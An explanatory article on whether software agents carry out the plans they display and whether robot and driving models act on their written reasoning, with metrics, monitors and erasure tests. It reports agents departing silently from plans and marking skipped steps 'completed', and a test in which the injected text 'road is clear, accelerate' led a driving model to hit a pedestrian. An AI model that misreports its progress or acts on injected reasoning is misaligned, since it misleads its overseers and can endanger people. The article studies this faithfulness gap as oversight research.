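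## Checking whether software agents carry out the plan they show

Software agents often depart from the plans they show, and how often depends on the model, the task and the length of the plan. A designer may therefore have to change the executor as well as the display.

### Why a written plan is usually only advice

In classical planning, the executor runs the planner's actions one after another. Most language-model agents work in a loop instead. At each step, a program sends the model a text containing the user's request, the plan, and a record of the agent's actions and observations so far. The model writes the next action, and the program runs it and adds the result to the text. Researchers call this a ReAct loop, from "reasoning" and "acting".

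The plan is only one passage in that text. The program doesn't check the next action against the plan, so the plan can guide the model without constraining it. After fifty steps, the plan may be a few lines among thousands of lines of code and error messages.

Engineers can give an agent one general plan for every task, or the agent can declare a plan, meaning that it writes one for the task at hand. Displays normally show declared plans, so studies of declared plans are the most relevant to whether users can believe what they see. The advantage of studying given plans is that researchers can change the plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it.

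Developers often assume that agents keep to their plans. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites earlier interviews in which developers sometimes treated a plan as a stand-in for the agent's work and put less effort into reviewing the code. The paper also reports new interviews with ten software practitioners, five of whom had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result.

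### Scoring a coding agent against a given plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software projects. They tested four models under eight plan settings. The standard plan has four phases:

- **Navigate:** find and read the relevant code
- **Reproduce:** write a new test that fails because of the bug
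- **Patch:** edit the code
- **Validate:** run new tests to check the fix

Rules assign each action to a phase. For example, running a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation afterwards. Running the project's existing tests counts as outside the plan. On a sample of 320 actions, the labels from the rules agreed almost perfectly with those from two human annotators.

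Liu and colleagues then calculate three scores for each run:

phase compliance = plan phases that appear in the run ÷ phases in the plan

order compliance = largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order ÷ phases in the plan

phase fidelity = phases in the plan ÷ all the different phases found in the plan or the run

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one low score pulls it down even when the other two are high.

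Two faulty runs from the paper show how this works. In one, the agent wrote and ran tests for four steps before it looked at the code. Navigation first appeared at step 5, reproduction at step 1, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. The longest rising sequence in 5, 1, 8, 10 has three numbers, so order compliance is 3/4. In the other, the agent read and patched the code, then submitted the patch without any tests. The overall scores below assume that neither run included actions outside the plan.

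| | Tests before reading the code | No tests at all |
|---|---|---|
| Phase compliance | 4/4 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Order compliance | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Phase fidelity | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Overall | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Neither run fixed the bug. The first scores 0.91 even though its first four actions would have surprised anyone who had read the plan. Order compliance depends only on when each phase first appears, so it doesn't show how many steps were out of place. A skipped phase lowers two of the three scores, which is why the second run scores so much lower.

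### Following the plan or following a habit

The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but often added other steps, such as running existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever did anything outside the four phases (its phase fidelity was 0.99), but it frequently skipped some or took them out of order. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction, especially on easier bugs, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. A general warning that "the agent may depart from this plan" would be of little use, because a user of GPT-5 mini should expect a missing test and a user of Devstral-small should expect extra steps.

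An agent that keeps to its plan may be doing what it would have done anyway. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, most Devstral-small runs still went through the four phases in order. When they told Devstral-small to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it still tended to reproduce the bug first. When they left reproduction out of the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still sometimes reproduced the bug, though less consistently than with no plan at all. The displayed plan could therefore predict what these agents do when it is the standard plan, but be wrong after somebody changes it.

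The plan does affect the results, though. All four models fixed fewer bugs without it, and DeepSeek-R1's performance dropped sharply even though it had followed the plan least. Liu and colleagues also found that a plan with a missing phase hurt performance more than having no plan. GPT-5 mini's performance dropped sharply when the plan left out validation, which it relied on to catch and correct bad patches. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is harder to interpret. In 349 runs without the reproduction phase, it wrote its commands in the wrong format, so many of its failures may have had little to do with the quality of the plan.

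Adding a sensible phase to a plan can also make an agent perform worse. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when the plan began with running the existing tests, probably because the long test output led it to work on problems with the test set-up. Users who edit a plan could harm performance in a similar way, as some of He and colleagues' participants did with the alarms.

Compliance is only a rough guide to whether a run will succeed. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly more on the bugs they fixed than on those they didn't. DeepSeek-V3 showed no significant difference. GPT-5 mini kept closer to the plan when a bug was hard, so it complied slightly more on the bugs it failed to fix, though the difference was not significant.

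### How often declared plans survive

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked three models to declare a plan and then work in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in the text. The tasks came from four benchmarks. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bug reports that Liu and colleagues also used.

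A program then checked whether each agent had carried out its declared steps in order. It ignored steps that weren't actions, tried to match each of the others to something the agent did, and allowed extra actions. In one example, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. The agent looked on two countertops before it found the mug, and the run still passed. If the agent had skipped cleaning the mug, the run would have received the same failing result as if the agent had ignored the whole plan. The program didn't check whether the actions worked.

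The table shows the percentage of runs that passed. Each range gives the lowest and highest results among the three models, and some groups of long plans are small.

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
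| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but its results table includes 12.1% for Gemma 4 on SWE-bench Verified. The WebArena ranges also differ between the text (66–69%) and the table (42–68%).

Such a strict check would by itself make the pass rate fall as plans get longer. If an agent carries out each step in turn with probability *p*, a plan of *n* steps passes with probability *p* to the power *n*. On Mind2Web, 31.5% of Qwen3.6's plans with four or five steps passed, which implies a *p* of about 0.77 if the typical length was 4.5. That value predicts a pass rate of 19% for plans of six or seven steps, and the actual rate was 18%.

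The same calculation comes within about seven percentage points of the real figure for ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. In most cases, longer plans may have failed more often only because they gave the agent more chances to make a mistake. The two exceptions are Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 on ALFWorld, where longer plans did much worse than predicted (5% instead of 36% for Gemma 4). The type of plan may matter there as well as its length. Gemma 4's hierarchical plans, which divide a task into subgoals, averaged ten steps and passed only 0.8% of the time.

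A *p* of 0.77 is more relevant than a pass rate of 31.5% to someone predicting only the next step. The pass rate, which is very low on most of these benchmarks, matters more when someone approves a ten-step plan and doesn't watch the agent carry it out.

All these percentages are approximate, because it is often unclear whether an agent followed its plan. Two people judged the same 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with each of them was similar (0.31 and 0.34).

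Users also cannot tell from a plan's appearance whether the agent will succeed. Another model rated the ALFWorld plans for quality, and its ratings barely correlated with success (at most 0.18).

### Fading plans and reminders

One possible reason for departures is that the plan loses influence as the text grows. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for this inside the network. They had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan early in each of 80 ALFWorld tasks and saved the full history of each run. They then made a copy of the history without the request for a plan and the model's reply. They fed both versions to the model and compared its activations just before each action:

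contrast = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sets of activations

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A contrast near zero means that deleting the plan made little difference. The average contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, about a quarter as large. The contrast fell similarly in a smaller Llama model.

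This doesn't show that the model forgot its plan. Mehta and Datta point out that, besides the plan, the two histories differ in length, the position of every later word and the flow of the conversation. The plan can also leak into the history without it, because after the first action both histories contain reasoning that the model wrote with the plan in view. If that reasoning includes "next I'll heat the tomato", part of the plan is in both histories, and the contrast will fall even if the plan still guides the agent. To separate these effects, researchers would need controls such as filler text of the same length or a plan with its steps shuffled.

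The pattern also didn't hold in a smaller exploratory test with Qwen3, where the contrast grew as the task went on. In 31 runs where the agent strayed from its plan, Mehta and Datta found that the contrast usually dropped below a set level before the first departure, by about four steps on average. But the contrast falls quickly in general, so the drop would often come first even if it were unrelated to the departure.

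If agents do follow a plan less closely as they work, repeating it might help. Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps. DeepSeek-V3 then followed it more closely, while the other three models followed it about as closely as before. Yet all four fixed more bugs, which suggests that the reminders worked partly by returning agents to the task when they had strayed, for instance into unrelated folders. *Drift No More?* (2025) similarly found that reminders of the goal reduced drift in long conversations.

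Mehta and Datta found no such benefit. On 30 ALFWorld tasks, agents that received their plan again solved almost exactly as many tasks as agents that didn't. In another test, they deleted older messages, as agents on long tasks often have to do to save space:

| What the agent could see | Successful runs (of 150) |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Instructions and the last four messages | 22.0% |
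| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

An agent needs to know what it has already done and found, and the plan doesn't contain that. The studies also differ in ways that could explain why only one found a benefit. Liu and colleagues reminded agents of a general method during coding tasks, while Mehta and Datta reminded them of specific steps during shorter household tasks. Reminders are easy enough to add that they are worth trying, but the designer has to test them on the particular agent, which can still ignore them.

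### Building the plan into the executor

A program can also enforce the plan. In Oota and colleagues' system, the model first chooses one of four types of plan, and a fixed rule passes the task to an executor built for that type:

- **Predefined:** the executor works through a fixed list and never changes it
- **Sequential:** the executor takes one step, looks at the result and may revise the remaining steps
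- **Hierarchical:** the executor divides the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers
- **Search:** the executor tries up to four different plans, each from a fresh start, and a judge picks the best result

With DeepSeek-V4, the share of tasks solved rose as follows.

| Benchmark | Plan as advice | Executor for the type the model chose | Best single type for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
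| ALFWorld | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.92 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.44 (hierarchical) |

The paper's main results, rises from 0.48 to 0.92 and from 0.36 to 0.44, compare the first column with the last. Oota and colleagues found the best plan type by running all four on every task, so a designer would need to do similar testing to get those gains. The model did less well when it chose the plan type itself, and it matched types to individual tasks no better than chance.

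Search also benefits from making several attempts. To see how much this mattered, Oota and colleagues ran the ordinary loop three times on each ALFWorld task and let the same judge choose the best run. This raised success only from 0.44 to 0.53, so extra attempts explain a small part of search's lead. But search works only where the environment can be reset, and an agent that has sent an email or paid a bill can't undo that to try another plan.

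In the enforced runs, the program hands out the steps in the declared order, so Oota and colleagues didn't run their order check on them. This makes the next step much easier to display correctly, but it doesn't mean that the agent will reach the end. Each run had a limit of 24 actions in the environment. On ALFWorld, hierarchical executors completed 79–85% of their planned steps but finished the whole plan in only 30–41% of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged nearly 14 steps, and the agent completed about two of them, though it still fixed 44% of the bugs. A display of such a plan should make clear that the agent may stop long before the last step.

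Sequential executors completed every planned step on ALFWorld, but they can rewrite the remaining steps as they go, so the completed plan may not be the one the user first saw. The predefined executor never changes its plan, so it should be the easiest to predict, but with DeepSeek-V4 it solved the fewest ALFWorld tasks of the four executors (0.56).

### Harmful departures and sensible ones

An agent that never changes its plan will carry on when the plan no longer fits. Suppose a coding agent plans to write a test that reproduces a bug, and then discovers that one of the project's existing tests already fails because of it. Using that test instead is sensible. Submitting the patch without checking it is not. Liu and colleagues' formulas nevertheless give the worse score to the sensible agent:

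| Departure | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an existing test to reproduce the bug | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Never validates the patch | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |

The first agent loses marks both for leaving out a phase and for doing something that isn't in the plan. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal, not as a target to maximise.

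*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Goal-Plan-Action framework, which handles revisions better. Language-model judges score the quality of a plan separately from the agent's adherence to it, since an agent can follow a bad plan exactly. If the agent replans, the adherence judge compares its later actions with the new plan, and the quality judge checks whether the new plan addresses the reason for the change.

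On 59 runs of a research agent, the adherence judge caught 89% of the adherence errors that human annotators had marked. Only about half of the errors it flagged matched ones the annotators had marked, though Jia and colleagues say that some of the others were real errors the annotators had missed. The judge is accurate enough to choose runs for a person to review, but a user alerted to every flag might soon ignore the alerts. It also can't score an agent that doesn't reveal its plan, and two of the three agents that Jia and colleagues studied didn't.

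An agent that rewrote its plan after every slip would get a perfect score if it were scored only against its latest plan. A designer should therefore report how closely the agent followed both the plan the user approved and the current one. A large gap between the two scores shows that the agent revises its plans a lot, and that users who remember the approved plan will often predict wrongly.

To judge whether a revised plan is acceptable, the designer needs something that stays fixed when the plan changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a task contract that records the outcome the user wants, what the agent should leave alone, what evidence will count as success, and the limits of the agent's authority. The bug-fixing agent's contract might require a test that fails before the patch and passes afterwards. The agent could use an existing test for this, but skipping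 validation would break the contract. The contract also guards against replanning based on a misread screen or a faulty result, which the paper lists as a risk on long tasks.

### Showing a revised plan

Someone who has read an agent's plan will keep using it to predict the agent's next step until they learn that the plan has changed. In *Plover*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) call changes that the agent doesn't disclose "silent adaptation". In their example, an unexpected window pops up while an agent is copying figures into a form, and the agent works around it without showing what it changed or why.

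Common ways of displaying plans can hide such changes. Under the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for messages between coding agents and the programs that display their work, each update contains the complete list of steps, and the display has to replace the old list with it. If the agent leaves out a step, the step disappears unless the display keeps the old list and compares the two. The protocol also lets the agent mark a step "cancelled", which keeps it visible. *Magentic-UI* (2025) shows a progress bar over the steps, which helps users keep their place in the plan but doesn't explain changes to it.

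Other systems show what has changed in the plan. The system in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) posts a short message listing the steps it has added or removed. Plover keeps completed steps as a fixed history and changes only the remaining ones. It presents each revision as a proposal that the user can inspect before the agent continues.

Venkatesan and colleagues gave Plover 38 difficult tasks, and it failed to complete 26 of them on its own. When a person stepped in about twice per task, results improved on 23 of the 26, and 17 of those succeeded fully. *Task-State Governance* (2026) notes that this person was the paper's first author, so ordinary users would probably do less well. The test measured how many failed tasks a person could help with, and it did not measure whether seeing the revisions helped anyone predict what the agent would do.

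For the bug-fixing agent, a useful message might read: "Step 2 has changed. Instead of writing a new test for the bug, I will use the existing date test, which already fails. Steps 3 and 4 are the same." This gives the old step, the new step, the reason for the change and the steps that still hold. The message should appear before the agent takes the new step. The agent should wait for approval only if the revision would break the task contract or lead to something hard to undo. If it asks every time, users can start approving out of habit. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

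An agent can also depart from its plan without announcing a revision, so there is no new plan to show. The agent's own reports may not reveal this, because it may mark a skipped step "completed". A separate program can compare the log of actions with the plan, using rules like those of Liu and colleagues, and report any mismatch, such as "The agent edited the code before running the test in step 2." Liu and colleagues suggest using the same comparison to decide when to remind the agent of its plan.

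## Checking whether robots and vehicles act on the reasoning they show

Some robots and self-driving systems write a short text before each movement, such as "Slow down for the red light ahead". They run on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. The text is easy to display, but like a software agent's plan, it is only one input to the next action, and in some systems it has almost no effect.

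### How the action can bypass the text

Suppose the fridge robot runs on such a model. From a picture of the kitchen and the instruction "Put the mug in the fridge", it writes "The gripper is empty, so open the door first". The part of the network that generates movements receives this sentence along with the picture and the instruction. In nearly every training example, all three inputs pointed to the same movement, so the network could learn from the picture alone to open the door first.

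The model's output follows this formula:

P(text, action | observation) = P(text | observation) × P(action | text, observation)

If the last term were P(action | text), the action could depend only on the text. Designers have a good reason to keep the observation in that term, because a sentence can't specify the exact angle of a door handle. But this also lets the network choose an action without relying on the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning in self-driving systems, warns that a text can look like reasoning even when a separate component produced the action.

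### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that explains

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model selected its action. For example, learning to write about traffic lights might make a network better at noticing them, even if its braking never depends on the sentence it writes.

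Their driving model writes a scene description, a justification and a named manoeuvre, then outputs a trajectory (a series of future positions). They check five links between these parts. The table shows invented failures in a scene where a fallen tree blocks the lane.

| Link | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Camera images to scene description | The description leaves out the tree |
| Scene description to justification | The justification mentions a cyclist who is not in the description |
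| Justification to manoeuvre | "The lane is blocked" leads to "keep lane" |
| Manoeuvre to trajectory | "Change lane left" comes with a path that stays in the lane |
| Justification to trajectory | The path does change lane, but only after it reaches the tree |

If each part produced the next, all five links would hold, so a failed check shows that the reasoning is not fully faithful. Passing every check doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful, because one part of the network could steer left in direct response to the tree while another generates a correct explanation of why steering left is right.

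Foutter and colleagues also compared two versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, from before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' reasoning texts differed and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's trajectory was closer to the expert driver's. Reinforcement learning often improved the trajectory even when the text stayed the same or got worse. Sideways positioning improved most reliably when the text improved too, so the text and the trajectory may be partly connected. The 200 samples were split into several groups, which were too small to show how strong the connection is.

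To improve consistency, the researchers trained a critic model to score the five links and used its scores as a reward for a driving model. They trained on scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training | Average position error | Outputs that passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 4.17 | 43.4% |
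| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward for accuracy and the five links | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, rewarding the links raised consistency by 18 percentage points but increased the position error by about 4%. The language model Gemini both judged the final outputs and provided labels for training the critic, so some of the gain may come from learning to match Gemini's judgments. Those judgments agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the link.

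Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model's text and trajectory both responded properly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it is a difference of five scenes versus three. The edited images also influenced both the text and the trajectory, so a model that ignored its text when planning the trajectory could still have passed.

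### Erasing the plan

A more direct test is to change the plan, keep every other input the same and measure the effect on the actions. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early version for language models, in which researchers altered the written reasoning and observed the model's behaviour. The Sokoban experiments that edited a network's activations followed the same logic, but a written plan is easier to edit because it requires no trained probe.

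Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, applied the test to a robot arm whose planner outputs waypoints. Each waypoint gives a target position, whether the gripper should be open, and how many steps the movement should take. The executor, a smaller network, receives the waypoints along with the camera images and the instruction. The researchers erased a target by replacing it with the arm's current position, which in effect tells the arm to stay still.

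The executor starts from random noise, so its movements vary slightly even when its inputs don't. Xie and colleagues used this variation as a yardstick:

sensitivity = change in actions when the target is erased ÷ change in actions when only the noise differs

Both changes are medians over 64 stretches of movement. In the original system, different noise changed the actions by 0.118, and erasing the target changed them by about 0.0007, so the sensitivity was 0.0007 ÷ 0.118, or 0.6%. Swapping the main camera image gave a sensitivity of 281%.

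They also measured how much the plan contributes to success:

usefulness = success rate with the plan − success rate with the targets erased

On a set of long tasks, the robot succeeded 91.0% of the time either way, so the usefulness was zero. If a designer drew the planner's targets on a video of the arm, they would usually look right, because the planner and the executor had both worked out from the same pictures where the arm should go. But if a user dragged a target to a new place, the arm would probably still go to the original place.

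Xie and colleagues then fed the target directly into every layer of the executor.

| Executor | Sensitivity | Success with the plan | Success with targets erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Target fed in directly | 348% | 15% | 1% |
| Target fed in directly, with safeguards | 42.6% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

The middle row shows why high sensitivity is not enough. In the training demonstrations, the distance from the arm to its target is roughly the sum of the movements the executor has to produce. The executor could learn to divide up that distance and largely ignore the images, which left it unable to correct its mistakes. The safeguards blurred the target during training, sometimes hid it, and used the direct route only in the early, coarse stage of generating a movement. With them in place, erasing the targets lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points, or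 37 of 500 attempts. The executor still succeeded in most attempts without the targets, so the images and the instruction usually contained enough information. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so another training run might give somewhat different figures.

### Replacing the text in driving models

*ORION* (2025), which introduced the driving model of the same name, describes the model's trajectories as following its reasoning. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that ORION's text matched its action 74–100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard.

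They then replaced the text while ORION drove along an empty road in a simulator. As a control, they removed ORION's own text and reinserted it, which changed nothing. The texts they wrote to make ORION brake did not make it brake more than usual, but a text that called for acceleration did make it brake more. They also took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step, then tried two meaningless variations.

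| Inserted text | Steps where the planned distance got shorter | Average change over three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The braking text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words, shuffled | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION's text affects its driving, but apparently not through what the text means. The text and the action usually agree because both depend on the same images.

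Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern: its text and actions agreed less often, but changing the text changed its plans. At medium range from a stopped car in its lane, text and actions agreed only 13% of the time. One reason is that the text kept calling for the vehicle to slow down after it had almost stopped. False text about a car ahead shortened the distance the vehicle planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 metres, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. After 5.9 seconds with the false text, the vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal. These effects may be smaller on real roads, because the simulator's images differ from those Alpamayo trained on and may have made it rely more on text.

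When a driving model acts on its written reasoning, mistakes in that reasoning affect the driving. Nguyen and colleagues inserted "road is clear, accelerate" into the reasoning of the driving model Alpamayo when there was a pedestrian near the kerb, and it hit the pedestrian in all four simulated runs. When the pedestrian was in the centre of the lane, it hit them in three of four runs. The inserted text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Without the inserted text, the model always stopped.

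Correcting the reasoning text can make the same model safer. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a second model to steer Alpamayo's wording away from likely errors as it generated the text. The share of correct texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and the collision rate on 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

A model that reasons well about a scene doesn't necessarily drive well, though. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, 2026) tested models on questions about cause and effect in traffic scenes and found no significant correlation across models between the accuracy of their answers and the accuracy of their trajectories.

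### A robot arm that uses its text only sometimes

Karnik and colleagues also used steering to correct the texts of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. These texts sometimes described the arm as holding an object when its gripper was empty. Steering raised the accuracy of claims about the grasp from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the arm's success rate over 1,509 simulated attempts hardly changed (78.9% before, 78.3% after).

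Most of the original texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. The fingers then moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and otherwise barely moved. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, because the measurement covered only the next ten time steps and the arm may still have been on its way to the object. That does less to explain the opposite movements. In another test, with 100 attempts per condition, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with a correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of the last three rates differed significantly from the first.

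Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a large effect in the same model. They used ten tasks set in the same scene, so the picture doesn't reveal which task the user wants. They gave the robot an instruction that named the wrong object, and the text it would have written for the correct instruction. Success was 47.8 percentage points higher than when the robot wrote its own text from the wrong instruction, but still 38.0 points below normal.

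The two results are compatible if the model uses its text mainly to identify a goal that its other inputs leave unclear. In Karnik and colleagues' tests the instruction was always correct, so the model could take the goal from there. A faithfulness test should therefore include cases where only the text contains the necessary information, or it may miss the text's influence. It should also include ordinary cases, because users will see those. Someone watching this arm carry out a clear instruction would learn little from its text about when the gripper will open or close.

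### Comparing text and trajectory during a drive

Passengers who only want to know the car's next manoeuvre need a text that matches it, even if the text doesn't cause it. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked how often the two match in 150 pairs of texts and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5. They judged 50 texts unreliable, mostly for describing something that wasn't in the scene. In 26 of the other 100 pairs, the trajectory didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Only 74 of the 150 pairs therefore had a reliable text that the trajectory carried out. The researchers chose varied scenes, so the rate on everyday drives may be different.

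They also built monitors to catch mismatches before the car moves, which is difficult. In one example, the text called for a nudge to the left, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the trajectory went from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, which matched the text. A monitor given only the raw positions flagged a mismatch, while one also given the lane's position accepted the trajectory.

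The best monitor was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, given the lane information. Among the 100 reliable texts, it caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matches. Trajectories that didn't match their text were also unsafe more often, 7 of 26 compared with 2 of 74 for those that did. However, people had already removed the unreliable texts from this test. On the road, the monitor could approve a trajectory that correctly follows a bad plan, so it would need a separate check that the text fits the scene.

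When the monitor finds a mismatch, the display should show the manoeuvre in the trajectory, since that is what the car is about to do. Correcting the display would not change an unsafe trajectory, so the system also needs a way to reject one.

### Choosing an action that fits the text

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, correct the action instead. In their example, a robot has to put soup and butter in a basket. Its text correctly reads that it needs to pick up the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese. Their system proceeds in three steps:

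1. The robot's model generates ten candidate sequences of movements for the current step in the text.
2. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end.
3. A vision-language model compares the predicted final picture with the text, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

Choosing the action sequence that best fits the text lets the text influence what the robot does, even though it may not have had that influence inside the network. If the text named the butter instead of the soup, the check would favour a different sequence. The method works only if at least one candidate fits the text. If each candidate has a 20% chance of fitting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten fits is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the network never produces a sequence in which the robot reaches for the soup, generating more candidates won't help.

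On familiar tasks, the robot succeeded 94–97% of the time. On new combinations of familiar tasks, the method improved on the alternatives by up to 15%. When the background and camera viewpoint changed, success fell to 45%, which was still more than 17% better than the next-best method. The experiments ran in simulation, where copies of the simulator could predict the outcomes very accurately. A real robot would need a learned world model or a digital copy of the room, and errors in either could lead it to choose the wrong sequence. The vision-language model can also misjudge fine details of a grasp.

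### Taking the explanation from the planner's own state

If a planner works by explicit rules, the designer can build the reasoning text from the values that determined the action. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal state of three rule-based driving planners, including the safety limits in force, the manoeuvres considered and the scores used to choose between them. A program turned each record into text with four parts: the scene, the constraint, the candidates and the decision. An invented example is "Car 12 metres ahead. Required gap 15 metres. Keeping speed fails the gap check. Slow down."

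Such a text is faithful to the rule-based planner as long as the program translates the record correctly. The planner could choose differently only if it used different values, and those values would appear in the text.

Gao and colleagues then trained a neural network on these texts and the matching trajectories. With three cameras, adding the detailed texts to the training reduced the average position error over three seconds by 45% and the share of trajectories with large errors from 8.3% to 6.4%. This shows that the texts are functional in Foutter and colleagues' sense. Gao and colleagues also describe the reasoning as tied to the motion by construction, but this guarantee applies only to the planners that supplied the examples. The neural network generates its own text and still receives the images when it outputs a trajectory, so, like any other vision-language-action model, it could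 learn to choose trajectories without using the text. Replacing its text, as Nguyen and colleagues did with ORION's, would test whether it does.

For the fridge robot, a designer could keep a classical planner for the order of the steps and use learned networks only for the movements. The line "Needs an empty gripper to open the door" could then come directly from the precondition that ruled out picking up the mug first. The designer would still need to run an erasure test to check that the executor carries out the step it receives.

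### When the robot follows its plan and still fails

A robot can act on its plan and still fail because a mug slips or someone has moved it. Wu and colleagues count every outcome that doesn't match the robot's text plan as a gap in faithfulness, including a clumsy grasp of the right object. A designer needs to separate these failures from cases where the robot doesn't act on its plan, because they require different repairs.

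*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, presents a system for each of three questions: whether the robot understood the request, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal picture of the world is still correct.

LIMP turns an instruction into explicit task constraints and a map of the relevant objects and places, which a person can inspect. If the user asks for the red book on the table and the map marks a different book, the user can see the misunderstanding before the robot moves. REALM keeps the robot's model of the scene up to date by predicting what each planned action will change and correcting the model afterwards, so the robot doesn't start the next instruction with an outdated model.

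PACTS learns skills that output movements and predictions of their symbolic effects, such as "mug in gripper" when the fridge robot grasps the mug. If the gripper's sensor shows that the fingers closed on nothing, the robot can plan again, and the display can replace "Picking up the mug" with "Grasp failed, trying again". Comparing the predicted effect with the sensor reading detects the failure but doesn't identify its cause. The predicted effect comes from the same learned model as the movement, so the model could predict "mug in gripper" while it generates a movement towards a bowl.

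What the user sees often helps to identify the cause. In the table, the display reads "Pick up the soup".

| Cause | What the user sees | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The executor bypasses the text | The arm heads for the cream cheese from the start | Change the text and see whether the arm changes direction |
| The grasp slips | The arm reaches the soup, closes and comes up empty | Compare the predicted effect with the gripper's sensor |
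| The map is out of date | The arm reaches accurately for the place where the soup used to be | Compare the map with a new camera image |
| The robot misunderstood the request | The arm picks up the soup, but the user asked for butter | Show the robot's interpretation before it starts |

The display is still useful after a slip because the user can expect the robot to try again. If the executor bypasses the text, the next line on the display may be no better a guide to the robot's actions than the last one, so the designer should remove the text until the executor passes an erasure test.

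A robot may state that it will reach for the soup and then move its arm toward the cream cheese, either because it has mistaken the cream cheese for soup or because its executor isn't following the text. The designer can distinguish these cases by drawing a box on the camera picture around the object that the planner has labelled "soup". If the box is around the cream cheese, the robot has misidentified the object, but if it is around the soup, the fault is in the executor.
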